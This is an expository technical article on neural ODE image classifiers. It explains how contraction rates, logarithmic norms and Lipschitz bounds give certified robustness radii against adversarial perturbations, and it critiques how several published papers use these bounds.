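# Contracting neural ODE classifiers and the certified radii derived from their Lipschitz bounds

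## Neural ODE classifiers and what a robustness certificate says

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a neural network whose hidden state follows a learned differential equation over a time interval from 0 to T. A neural ODE classifier uses the state at time T to assign an input, typically an image, to one of several classes. The equation is contracting if nearby trajectories converge exponentially. The rate of convergence then limits how much a change to the input can grow through the network. One can use that limit to compute a certified radius, which is a distance within which no change to the input alters the prediction.

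*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced this family of models. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, its network had a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for a residual network with nearly three times as many parameters. The paper was not concerned with robustness, but researchers soon took up the subject, partly because differential equations have a century of stability theory that ordinary network layers lack.

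### Encoder, flow and head

The classifier has three parts:

$$z(0)=\phi(x),\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=f(z(t),t)\quad (0\le t\le T),\qquad y=\psi(z(T)).$$

Here x is the input (784 pixel values for an MNIST image), z is the hidden state and y contains one score per class. The encoder φ maps the input to the initial state z(0). The vector field f, a small neural network, determines the flow, which is the map from z(0) to the final state z(T). The head ψ maps z(T) to the scores, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

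Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022) write the model in exactly this form in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, with a convolutional layer as the encoder for MNIST. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) still uses the same three parts and calls them the feature extractor, neural ODE and classifier. An encoder is convenient because a flow cannot change the dimension of its state, and the hidden state often needs a different size from the image. Some models have no encoder. In *Augmented Neural ODEs*, Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) feed the input directly into the equation and put a linear layer after it.

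A computer can rarely follow the flow exactly, so it takes steps. The simplest scheme, forward Euler, moves the state a short way along the current velocity:

$$z_{k+1}=z_k+h\,f(z_k,t_k),\qquad t_k=kh,\quad k=0,\dots,T/h-1.$$

This is a residual network, in which every layer adds a correction to its own input. The usual residual network has h = 1 and separate weights in each layer. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) uses T = 0.1 and h = 0.01, so the flow becomes ten residual layers.

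The correspondence is looser in the other direction. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, took a residual network of N layers with step 1/N and bounded its distance from a matching differential equation. If the field f has Lipschitz constant L in the state (the term is defined below), the distance is at most

$$\frac{e^{L}-1}{2L}\cdot\frac{C_N}{N},$$

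where C_N measures how fast the velocity changes along the trajectory. The bound shrinks with depth only if the weights vary smoothly from layer to layer. In one of their examples the weight flips between 1 and −1 and each layer adds its square, divided by N. The residual network then ends at 1 and the interpolated differential equation at 1/3, however many layers there are. A theorem about the flow is therefore not yet a theorem about the layers that a computer runs.

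### Perturbations and Lipschitz constants

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier get it wrong. Its size is commonly measured in the l2 or l-infinity norm. The l2 ball of radius r around an image x contains every image whose Euclidean distance from x is at most r. The l-infinity ball contains every image in which no pixel differs from x by more than r. Balls of the same radius can differ greatly in size, so a radius means little without its norm. On MNIST, changing all 784 pixels by 0.03 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.03 but an l2 distance of 0.03 × √784 = 0.84.

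An attack is an algorithm that searches such a ball for a misclassified point. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel in the direction that raises the training loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the point back to the ball whenever a step takes it outside.

A certificate works from the opposite side and rules out every point in the ball at once. The tool is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a map can stretch the distance between two inputs. A map F has Lipschitz constant at most L if

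$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

For a linear map in the Euclidean norm, the constant is the largest singular value of its matrix. Constants multiply under composition, so the whole classifier obeys

$$\mathrm{Lip}(\text{scores})\le \mathrm{Lip}(\text{head})\cdot\mathrm{Lip}(\text{flow})\cdot\mathrm{Lip}(\text{encoder}).$$

If the encoder has Lipschitz constant 3, the flow 0.5 and the head 2, their product is 3, so two images at distance 0.1 have scores at most 0.3 apart. The product can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the direction one part stretches most need not be the one the next part stretches most.

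The Lipschitz bounds apply to the classifier's scores. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that the decision cannot be Lipschitz unless the classifier gives every input the same label. A Lipschitz map is continuous, but the predicted class jumps when the input crosses the boundary between two classes. Certificates therefore use the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. Because the bound limits how fast the scores can change as the input moves, a positive margin is guaranteed to stay positive within some distance of the input, and that distance is a certified radius.

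The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and it does not indicate whether the label is right. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong at some input gets a certificate that it stays wrong nearby. The usual metric, certified accuracy at radius r, therefore counts only test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r.

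### Noise, attacks and certificates

Papers on robust neural ODEs report three kinds of accuracy that are easy to confuse: accuracy under random noise, accuracy under attack, and certified accuracy. In an invented example with ten test images and an l2 ball of radius 0.5 around each, the classifier labels nine images correctly. Random noise of length 0.5 changes none of those nine answers, so accuracy under noise is 90%. Three of the nine have an adversarial example somewhere in the ball, so the true robust accuracy is 60%. An attack finds adversarial examples for only two of those three, so accuracy under attack is 70%. A certificate based on a cautious Lipschitz bound reaches radius 0.5 for only four of the six robust images, so certified accuracy is 40%. In practice, the true robust accuracy is unknown, but it lies between 40% and 70%. A stronger attack may lower the upper figure, and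 a tighter Lipschitz bound may raise the lower one.

Noise is the weakest of these tests because in high dimension a random perturbation almost always has only a small component toward the decision boundary. Suppose an MNIST image lies at l2 distance 0.5 from a flat decision boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 per pixel has a typical length of 2.8, more than five times the distance an attacker needs. But only the component perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it, and that component has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the image crosses about once in 3.5 million draws.

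Accuracy under attack is better evidence, but it depends on the attack, and neural ODEs have supplied a striking case. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, replaced the first convolution of a small residual network with a stabilised ODE block. They then attacked it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with l-infinity changes of up to 0.031:

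| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.57% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 62.35% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 55.43% |
| SPSA, which needs no gradients | 11.68% |
| CW, which uses a different loss function | 0% |

Judged by 20-step PGD alone, the network beat a residual network trained to withstand attacks, which scored 45.24%. Huang and colleagues traced this apparent robustness to the numerical solver, whose adaptive step sizes distorted the gradients that PGD follows. When they used fixed steps of size 1 in a larger network, both the stabilised block and a plain neural ODE fell to 0% even under PGD.

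They also had a stability theorem for their block, which guarantees that for every tolerance on the output there is some input radius that keeps the output within it. The theorem does not give the size of that radius, so they could not have used it to foresee the problem.

The main papers on contracting neural ODEs also rely on weaker evidence than a certificate when they measure robustness on images. Zakwan and colleagues' 2022 paper reports MNIST accuracy under random noise, and their 2025 paper adds FGSM and PGD attacks. The theorems in these papers could be used to derive certified accuracy, but the experiments don't report it.

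### Why trajectories that never cross are not enough

The belief that neural ODEs are naturally robust comes largely from *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019). Yan, Du and colleagues compared an ODE network with a convolutional network that had the same encoder and head and about the same number of parameters. They measured accuracy on images that the models classified correctly before perturbation. After training on clean images only, the ODE network kept 42.1% accuracy on MNIST under FGSM with l-infinity size 0.3, while the convolutional network kept 24.0%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the ODE network kept 43.0% and the convolutional network 13.7% under FGSM of size 5/255.

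On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ODE network's lead was within the spread between training runs. After training with added noise, its accuracy under PGD of size 3/255 was 29.8%, against 28.6% for the convolutional network. In the paper's appendix, Yan and colleagues gave the convolutional network 20 residual blocks with shared weights, to match the 20 solver steps of the ODE network. The ODE network's lead on MNIST under FGSM of size 0.3 then fell from eighteen points to 3.7 (53.4% against 49.7%). Some of the original advantage may have come from applying the same weights many times, which a discrete network can also do.

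Yan and colleagues base their explanation on a classical uniqueness theorem. If f is continuous in time and Lipschitz in the state, two trajectories that start at different points are never at the same point at the same time. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional state, where a trajectory that starts between two others stays between them. A slightly perturbed input that starts between two neighbours must therefore end between their end points. They conclude that neural ODEs are intrinsically robust, whereas a convolutional network has no such bound.

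Later papers adopted the idea. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2021) take the intrinsic robustness as established and build on it. *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs* (2022) repeats the non-crossing argument for medical images.

The argument yields no usable number, because even on a line the two neighbours can end up far apart. For example, trajectories of dz/dt = 5z never meet, but the distance between any two of them grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148, over one unit of time.

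In two or more dimensions, neighbouring trajectories no longer sandwich a trajectory, because it can pass around them. If the vector field changes over time, trajectories can also pass through the same point at different times, as *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) notes. A full ring of neighbours still encloses the point, because the flow is a homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse), but the flow can stretch that ring to any length. For example, if dz₁/dt = 5z₁ and dz₂/dt = −5z₂, then after one unit of time a ring of radius 0.01 around the origin becomes an ellipse reaching 1.48 in one direction and less than 0.0001 in the other. Dupont and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained to separate a disc from the ring of points around it, where the flow squeezed the disc through gaps between the training points.

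Every neural ODE with a Lipschitz vector field has non-crossing trajectories, so this property does not distinguish robust models from fragile ones. A Lipschitz bound does not distinguish neural ODEs from convolutional networks either, because standard feed-forward networks without attention layers are also Lipschitz. A given change in input can change their output by only a bounded amount, though the bound is usually large and its exact size unknown.

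Yan and colleagues knew of a quantitative bound, Grönwall's inequality, which limits the distance between two end states to at most e^{KT} times the distance between the initial states, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the vector field. They did not use it because K is hard to control. The bound also cannot show that distances shrink, because K is never negative and so the factor is never below 1. For dz/dt = −5z with T = 1, the inequality allows distances to grow 148-fold, but they actually shrink to less than a hundredth of their initial size.

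Their alternative was to remove f's explicit dependence on time and add a training penalty on movement after time T. The inequality behind this penalty compares a trajectory only with later points on the same trajectory. In a high-dimensional space, an attacker's perturbation will almost never land on one of those points.

It is also not enough for trajectories to converge eventually, because the head acts on the state at time T. Zakwan and colleagues (2025) point out that trajectories of a convergent system can still be arbitrarily far apart after a finite time.

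Contraction closes this gap by limiting the distance between trajectories at every moment. A flow has contraction rate c > 0 in a given norm if the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as e^{−ct}. If c = 0, distances never grow, and the flow is called non-expansive. To derive a certificate, one first constrains the vector field to guarantee a contraction rate, which means the flow's Lipschitz constant is at most e^{−cT}. Multiplying this by the Lipschitz bounds for the encoder and the head gives a Lipschitz bound for the scores. This bound and the margin at a particular input determine the certified radius there.

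## How a contraction rate bounds the sensitivity of the flow

The velocities at two points determine whether the distance between them is growing or shrinking, so one can derive a contraction rate from the vector field without solving the differential equation. This is useful because nobody can confirm a rate by following every pair of trajectories.

### From the vector field to the distance

Take two trajectories z(t) and z′(t) of the same equation dz/dt = f(z, t). The square of their Euclidean distance changes at the rate

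$$\frac{d}{dt}\|z-z'\|^2=2\,\langle f(z,t)-f(z',t),\;z-z'\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Only the part of the relative velocity that lies along the line between the two points counts. A relative velocity at right angles to that line turns the pair without changing its length. Now suppose that some number ν satisfies

$$\langle f(z,t)-f(z',t),\;z-z'\rangle\le \nu\,\|z-z'\|^2\quad\text{for all }z,z',t.$$

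This is the one-sided Lipschitz condition, and ν may be negative. Under it, the squared distance grows at a rate of at most 2ν times itself. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, complete the proof by multiplying the squared distance by e^{−2νt}. The derivative of this product is never positive, so the product never exceeds its initial value. Taking the square root gives

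$$\|z(t)-z'(t)\|\le e^{\nu t}\,\|z(0)-z'(0)\|.$$

If ν = −c for some c > 0, the flow contracts at rate c, and its Lipschitz constant at time T is at most e^{−cT}. If ν = 0, the flow is non-expansive. If ν > 0, the bound still holds but allows distances between trajectories to grow.

The condition is one-sided because it limits how fast two points can separate but not how fast they can approach each other. The ordinary Lipschitz constant K in Grönwall's inequality limits both speeds. For dz/dt = −5z, K is 5 but ν is −5, so the new bound at T = 1 is e^{−5}, which is the factor by which distances actually shrink. The field −z³ has no global Lipschitz constant, but it satisfies the one-sided condition with ν = 0.

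The bound depends on c and T only through their product. Making the field ten times as fast and running it for a tenth of the time raises the rate tenfold but leaves the flow unchanged, so a rate means little without its time interval. At c = 1, the factor is 0.37 for T = 1 but 0.905 for T = 0.1, the interval Zakwan and colleagues used in their 2025 experiments.

### The logarithmic norm of the Jacobian

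The one-sided condition still compares pairs of points. For a differentiable field, it is enough to look at one point at a time, using the Jacobian J(z, t), the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to the state. Write v = z − z′ and follow the number ⟨f(z′ + sv, t), v⟩ as s runs from 0 to 1. By the mean value theorem, its total change equals ⟨Jv, v⟩, with J evaluated somewhere on the segment between the two points. The antisymmetric part of J contributes nothing to ⟨Jv, v⟩. The symmetric part contributes at most its largest eigenvalue times ‖v‖². One can therefore take

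$$\nu=\sup_{z,t}\,\mu_2\big(J(z,t)\big),\qquad \mu_2(A)=\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\frac{A+A^{\top}}{2}\right).$$

μ₂ is the logarithmic norm for Euclidean distance. A flow contracts at rate c if μ₂ of its Jacobian is at most −c at every state and time. Aminzare and Sontag (2014), in *Contraction methods for nonlinear systems*, prove that the distance between two trajectories then shrinks at rate c or faster in any convex region, as long as both trajectories stay inside it. Activation functions such as the ReLU have no derivative at some points, but the one-sided Lipschitz condition still covers them because it doesn't involve derivatives.

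Every other norm has its own logarithmic norm, which comes from the general definition

$$\mu(A)=\lim_{h\to0^+}\frac{\|I+hA\|-1}{h}.$$

Multiplying by I + hA takes one short forward Euler step of dz/dt = Az, so μ(A) is the fastest rate at which such a step can stretch the difference between two states. For the l-infinity norm, μ(A) is the largest row sum of A after each off-diagonal entry is replaced by its absolute value.

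Whether a flow contracts can depend on the norm. The matrix with rows (−1, 1.5) and (0, −1) has logarithmic norm −0.25 in the Euclidean norm but +0.5 in the l-infinity norm. Its flow therefore contracts in the Euclidean norm, while some differences between trajectories initially grow in the l-infinity norm. This is why a Euclidean contraction rate does not directly give an l-infinity certificate.

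The test on the Jacobian is also necessary for contraction at rate c. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability* (2021) shows for a general norm that the one-sided condition, the bound on the logarithmic norm and the exponential bound on trajectories are equivalent. So if all distances shrink at rate c from every starting time, the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian must be at most −c everywhere. Proving a better rate for the same field requires changing the norm, restricting the region or no longer requiring distances to decrease at every moment.

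Most of this theory is older than neural networks. Aminzare and Sontag trace the idea to work by D. C. Lewis in the 1940s. Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii independently introduced the logarithmic norm, also called the "matrix measure", in the late 1950s, and Dahlquist used it to study numerical methods for differential equations. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine brought the subject to wide attention in control theory in 1998 with *On Contraction Analysis for Nonlinear Systems*. In *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, Davydov and Bullo (2024) credit them with the term "contraction analysis" and list eight names for the one-sided condition or something very close to it, including "uniformly decreasing maps" and "dissipative Lipschitz maps".

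### When the field changes over time

A single rate for the whole interval can be wasteful. If ν(t) is the largest logarithmic norm over all states at time t, the same proof gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}(\text{flow})\le\exp\!\left(\int_0^T\nu(t)\,dt\right).$$

Suppose ν is 2 until t = 0.1 and −1 from then until T = 1. The integral is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so the flow at least halves every distance. Using the largest value of ν throughout would give a bound of e², or about 7.4. This flow has no positive contraction rate over the whole interval, because distances may grow before t = 0.1. A certificate can still use the factor of one half, because the head receives only the final state.

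In *Contractivity of Neural ODEs*, Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) set up this calculation for the field σ(A(t)z + b), where σ is the activation function. At each time they look for the combination of activation slopes that gives the largest logarithmic norm, then integrate numerically over time.

Some models also feed the image into the vector field, so that a perturbation keeps acting after time 0. Davydov and Bullo give a bound for this case. If the field contracts at rate c for every fixed image x and has Lipschitz constant ℓ in x, then

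$$\|z(T)-z'(T)\|\le e^{-cT}\|z(0)-z'(0)\|+\frac{\ell}{c}\left(1-e^{-cT}\right)\|x-x'\|.$$

If c, ℓ, T and the encoder's Lipschitz constant are all 1, the two terms are 0.37 and 0.63. They sum to 1, so contraction no longer reduces the perturbation. A longer interval doesn't help, because as the first term approaches 0, the second approaches ℓ/c, which is also 1.

### Stable eigenvalues are not enough

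The solutions of a linear equation dz/dt = Az all tend to zero exactly when every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. It is tempting to apply the same test to the Jacobian of a neural ODE, but it says too little about what happens by time T. Consider

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-1&10\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad e^{At}=e^{-t}\begin{pmatrix}1&10t\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The linear flow x′ = Ax, where A has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), can amplify a perturbation before it decays. Both eigenvalues of A are −1, but its symmetric part has eigenvalues 4 and −6, so its Euclidean logarithmic norm is 4. The second coordinate feeds into the first much faster than either decays. An initial difference of (0, 0.1) therefore grows to about (0.37, 0.04) at t = 1, which is 3.7 times as long. The largest possible stretch peaks just before t = 1 and stays above 1 until about t = 3.6. If the classifier head reads the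 state at T = 1, the eventual decay comes too late to offset this growth.

The logarithmic norm is never smaller than the largest real part of the eigenvalues. The two can differ only when the matrix is not symmetric, which is usually the case for the weight matrices of a neural network.

When the Jacobian changes over time, stable eigenvalues do not even guarantee eventual decay. Suppose the equation alternates between A and its transpose, following each for one unit of time. The eigenvalues are always −1, yet the fastest-growing difference between two solutions grows without limit, by a factor of 13.8 every two units of time. Guglielmi and colleagues point out that neural ODEs have this problem even with constant weights, because the activation slopes change as the state moves. They therefore bound the logarithmic norm over all slopes that the activation function allows.

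### Weighted norms and the overshoot constant

The matrix A does contract if one measures distance differently. Choose a positive definite matrix P and define the length of a vector v as √(vᵀPv). Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, give the corresponding condition for rate c:

$$J^{\top}P+PJ\preceq-2c\,P.$$

The symbol ⪯ means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalue. Aminzare and Sontag show that every linear system with stable eigenvalues satisfies such a condition for some P and some positive c. In this sense, stability and contraction are equivalent for constant linear systems, but only in a norm chosen to suit the matrix.

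A certificate for images needs a bound in the norm that measures the perturbation. If λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P, the weighted length of v lies between √λ_min‖v‖ and √λ_max‖v‖. Converting to the weighted norm at time 0 and back at time T gives

$$\|z(T)-z'(T)\|\le\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(P)}{\lambda_{\min}(P)}}\;e^{-cT}\,\|z(0)-z'(0)\|.$$

The factor in front, the overshoot constant, equals the square root of the condition number of P. Any Euclidean radius must be divided by this constant, or the claimed radius will be too large by that factor.

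For the matrix A, let P have diagonal entries 1 and s², so that a difference in the second coordinate counts s times as much. This makes sense because such a difference will soon feed into the first coordinate. The rate becomes 1 − 5/s and the overshoot constant is s:

| Weight s | Rate c | Overshoot constant | Euclidean bound at T = 1 | Euclidean bound at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | −4 | 1 | 54.6 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
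| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 6.1 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 50 | 20.3 | 0.0062 |

The true factors are 3.7 at T = 1 and 0.0045 at T = 10. The best weight depends on the time interval, and the weight with the highest rate is a poor choice for a short interval. No weight can bring the bound at T = 1 below 1, because the flow has expanded some Euclidean distances by then.

One can often lose less than the full overshoot constant. Instead of converting the norm around the flow alone, one measures the encoder from the Euclidean norm into the weighted norm, and the head from the weighted norm back into the Euclidean one. For a linear encoder W_e and a linear head W_h, the bound on the scores becomes

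$$\|W_hP^{-1/2}\|\;e^{-cT}\;\|P^{1/2}W_e\|.$$

This is never worse than multiplying the separate Euclidean bounds by the overshoot constant. It is better when the encoder's output varies little in the heavily weighted directions, or when the head's output depends little on the lightly weighted ones.

In Lohmiller and Slotine's version of the theory, the weight matrix P can vary with state and time. The contraction condition then has an additional term for the rate at which P changes along a trajectory. In the overshoot constant, λ_max becomes the largest eigenvalue of P over all states and times, and λ_min the smallest.

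Definitions of contraction differ in how they treat this constant. Davydov and Bullo define contraction as exponential convergence "without overshoot", which means the constant is 1, in any chosen norm. Zakwan and colleagues also set it to 1 in their 2025 paper, using the Euclidean norm, but their 2022 paper allows any constant C > 0 in front of the exponential. A flow that is contracting only in this looser sense has no usable bound at time T unless C is known.

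The notation for weights also varies. Aminzare and Sontag define the weighted length as ‖Pv‖, so the overshoot constant is the condition number of P, not its square root.

### A factor of two in published rates

Papers also define the contraction rate differently. The squared distance shrinks at twice the rate of the distance, and J + Jᵀ is twice the symmetric part of J. If every eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ is below −ρ, the logarithmic norm is below −ρ/2, so distances are guaranteed to shrink only at rate ρ/2.

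The 2025 paper by Zakwan and colleagues mixes the two conventions. It defines the contraction rate ρ by distances that shrink like e^{−ρt}, but treats this as equivalent to bounding J + Jᵀ above by −ρ. For dz/dt = −0.6z, J + Jᵀ is −1.2, which meets that bound for ρ = 1, but distances shrink only like e^{−0.6t}. A certificate that uses e^{−ρT} based on that bound could overstate the radius by a factor of e^{ρT/2}, which is about 2.7 for ρ = 2 and T = 1. The error doesn't affect the paper's accuracy figures, which were measured under noise and attacks.

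Their 2022 paper, which introduced the contractive Hamiltonian design CH-NODE, bounds the sensitivity of the flow by e^{−ρT/2}. Davydov and Bullo, like Bullo and colleagues, avoid the problem by including the factor of 2 in the condition, as in the weighted inequality above, so c is the rate at which the distance itself shrinks.

### How loose the bound can be

*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (De Marinis, Murari and colleagues, 2025) reports on an MNIST classifier trained without constraining the logarithmic norm. The classifier has a linear encoder, the field σ(Az + b) over one unit of time, and a linear head of norm 1. After training, the largest logarithmic norm over all allowed activation slopes was about 4.65, so the Lipschitz bound on the flow is e^{4.65}, or about 105. For the same margin, encoder and head, the certified radius would be about 105 times smaller than with a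 non-expansive flow.

This classifier is fragile, with accuracy falling from 97.7% on clean images to 49.5% under FGSM of size 0.06 and 6.2% at size 0.12. De Marinis and colleagues conclude from the positive logarithmic norm that unconstrained neural ODEs are "intrinsically expansive". A positive logarithmic norm indicates that some differences can grow for a moment at some states, but not that the flow ever stretches a difference between two images 105-fold by time 1. The attack results don't show such stretching either, because an FGSM change of 0.06 per pixel can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.68, which may be enough to change the predicted class without it.

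The bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant because it uses the largest logarithmic norm over all states at every moment. That maximum may occur at a state that no image ever reaches. Even if a trajectory passes through that state, the direction that grows fastest there may shrink a moment later. The matrix A shows that this second effect can be large on its own. A is constant, so the logarithmic norm is the same at every state, but the Euclidean bound at T = 1 is still 54.6, while the true factor is 3.7. The difference between two trajectories starts to grow at rate 4 but soon turns towards a direction in which it shrinks.

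One remedy is to take the largest logarithmic norm over a smaller region. *Existence of globally attracting solutions for one-dimensional viscous Burgers equation* (2014), a computer-assisted proof about a model of fluid flow, uses a bound of this kind, which has to hold only on a compact convex set that contains the trajectories. For a classifier, one would have to prove that the set contains every trajectory that starts from the image with a perturbation up to a chosen size, and the resulting bound would apply only to perturbations up to that size.

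Bullo and colleagues describe a further refinement for when one of the two trajectories is known, as in certifying a particular image. They enclose the states in a box, with an interval for each coordinate. An ordinary interval bound on the Jacobian lets every coordinate vary in every entry, but the refined bound lets only the first j coordinates vary in column j and fixes the rest at their values on the known trajectory. This usually shrinks the set of possible matrices and lowers their largest logarithmic norm. On a model of a robot arm, the refinement gave a much tighter enclosure of the arm's reachable states.

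## From the Lipschitz bound and the margin to a certified radius

The flow's Lipschitz bound limits how far apart two final states can be. Deriving a certified radius from it also requires a bound on how much a perturbation can change the differences between class scores.

### The radius theorem

Let F be the function from an image to its class scores, and let L be a bound on its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. If M(x) is the margin at image x, no perturbation shorter than

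$$r(x)=\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

changes the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this in a few lines. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the predicted class's score by a and a rival's score by b. These are two entries of a score vector whose total change has length at most L‖δ‖, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The gap between the two scores changes by a − b, and

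$$|a-b|\le\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\le\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The margin M(x) is the smallest gap between the predicted class's score and any other class's score, so if M(x) exceeds √2 L‖δ‖, every gap stays positive and the prediction does not change under the perturbation δ.

In the worst case, the predicted class's score falls by L‖δ‖/√2 and the rival's rises by the same amount. A cruder bound that allows each score to change by the full L‖δ‖ puts 2L in the denominator and makes the radius 29% smaller. Brau and colleagues state the theorem for any l_p norm, replacing √2 with 2^{1−1/p}, which is 2 for the l-infinity norm and 1 for the l1 norm.

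Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. It is better to apply the theorem to the scores, before the softmax. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, so one could also certify with the gap between two probabilities and the bound L/2. But a score gap g produces a probability gap of at most g/2, so the resulting radius is never larger than the one from the scores. It also cannot exceed √2/L, because a probability gap is at most 1.

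### The sharper form for a linear head

The heads of neural ODE classifiers are often linear, with one row of weights w_j for each class. The gap between classes y and j then depends on the final state only through w_y − w_j. If the final state moves by Δz, the gap changes by the inner product of w_y − w_j and Δz, which is at most ‖w_y − w_j‖‖Δz‖. The biases cancel. Combining this with the bounds for the encoder and a flow with contraction rate c gives

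$$r(x)=\min_{j\ne y}\;\frac{F_y(x)-F_j(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|\;e^{-cT}\;\mathrm{Lip}(\text{encoder})}.$$

This radius is at least as large as the one from the general theorem with the same bounds, because ‖w_y − w_j‖ is at most √2 times the norm of the weight matrix. It can be much larger when the rows share large entries. For a head with rows (100, 1) and (100, −1), the general theorem uses √2 × 141 ≈ 200, but the difference between the rows has length 2. The shared entry of 100 contributes equally to both scores, so it cannot change their order.

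The minimum has to run over all rival classes because a class other than the runner-up may limit the radius. For example, a runner-up that is 1 behind with a row difference of 3 allows a larger perturbation than a rival that is 1.2 behind with a row difference of 6.

For a nonlinear head, one bounds the Lipschitz constant of each score gap directly. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) calls this constant the margin Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes the corresponding test, which checks each rival class separately for a chosen radius. If the flow contracts in a weighted norm, the earlier bound for linear encoders and heads applies, with the row w_y − w_j replacing the head's full weight matrix.

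### An example, with and without an encoder bound

For example, an encoder has Lipschitz bound 2, the flow has c = 1 and T = 1, and the only rival class has a score gap of 1 and a row difference of length 3. The gap can change by at most 3 × e⁻¹ × 2 ≈ 2.21 per unit of input distance, so the certified radius is 1/2.21, or about 0.45. If the flow were only non-expansive, the same gap would give a radius of 1/6, or about 0.17.

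Suppose the encoder can stretch distances by a factor of k. The certified radius becomes 0.91/k, which is 0.0045 for k = 200. If k has no finite bound, the certified radius is zero. A contracting flow alone is not enough to certify a radius around the input, because the encoder may map two nearly identical images to initial states that are arbitrarily far apart. The flow then shrinks the difference between those states only by a factor of e.

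The 2022 paper by Zakwan and colleagues has this gap. They infer from their bound on the flow that a small input perturbation will not change the output significantly, but they give no Lipschitz bound for the convolutional encoder of their MNIST classifier. A convolution always has a finite Lipschitz constant, so one could compute the missing factor from the trained weights. An encoder with a standard attention layer would be harder to bound, because Brau and colleagues note that such a layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

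The encoder bound must include everything between the image and the initial state. Appending zeros to the image has Lipschitz constant 1, so it leaves the bound unchanged. At test time, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a learned factor divided by that channel's standard deviation, and this ratio can be well above 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that these layers can cancel a constraint on the weights around them. The bound must also include preprocessing, such as the common step of dividing MNIST pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.31. If the encoder bound of 2 covers only the layers after this step, the radius in the original pixel units is 0.14 instead of 0.45.

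### Why a faster rate need not enlarge the radius

A higher contraction rate gives a larger radius only if the score gap stays the same. The flow dz/dt = −cz multiplies every initial state by e^{−cT} and, if the head has no biases, every score gap by the same factor. The Lipschitz bound also shrinks by this factor, so c cancels from the radius. In the example above, raising c from 1 to 3 reduces the gap from 1 to 0.135 and the Lipschitz bound from 2.21 to 0.299, so the radius stays at 0.45.

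Only the scale of the scores has changed. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) observe in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all scores by a positive number leaves the decision boundary, the accuracy and the robustness to attacks unchanged. *CANDOR* (2026), a work on medical imaging, makes the same point by noting that rescaling the head does not change the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant.

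The argument extends to any neural ODE whose field may depend on time. Given a solution z(t) of dz/dt = f(z, t), define u(t) = e^{−ct}z(t). Then

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-c\,u+e^{-ct}f(e^{ct}u,t).$$

If f satisfies the one-sided Lipschitz condition with constant ν, the new field satisfies it with ν − c. One can therefore make the flow contract at any rate by choosing c large enough, and multiplying the head's weights by e^{cT} restores the original scores exactly. For the unconstrained MNIST classifier of De Marinis and colleagues, where ν is about 4.65 and T = 1, choosing c = 5.65 gives a flow that contracts at rate 1. The head's weights become 284 times as large, and the Lipschitz bound for the flow and head together is still about 105. A contraction rate is therefore evidence of robustness only if one also bounds the encoder and the head.

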